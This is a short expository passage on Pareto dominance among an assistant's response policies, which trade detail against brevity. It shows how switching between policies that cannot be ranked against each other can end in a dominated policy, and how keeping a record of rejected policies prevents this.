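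This objection doesn't affect Pareto dominance, which compares policies on one objective at a time and needs no exchange rate. Even if detail and brevity are incommensurable, the builder can still discard the padded policy, (6, 2), in favour of C. But no policy on the front is then best for the user. Several are not worse than any other, and the builder can't use the scores to choose between them.

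Choosing freely among unranked policies can also go wrong over time. Suppose the assistant starts with C and switches to B, (0, 10), which is neither better nor worse for this user. It then switches to the padded policy, which is also unranked against B because it has more detail but less brevity. Neither switch looks like a mistake on its own, but the user ends up with a policy that C dominates. The assistant can prevent this by recording the policies it has given up and refusing to switch to any policy that one of them dominates.
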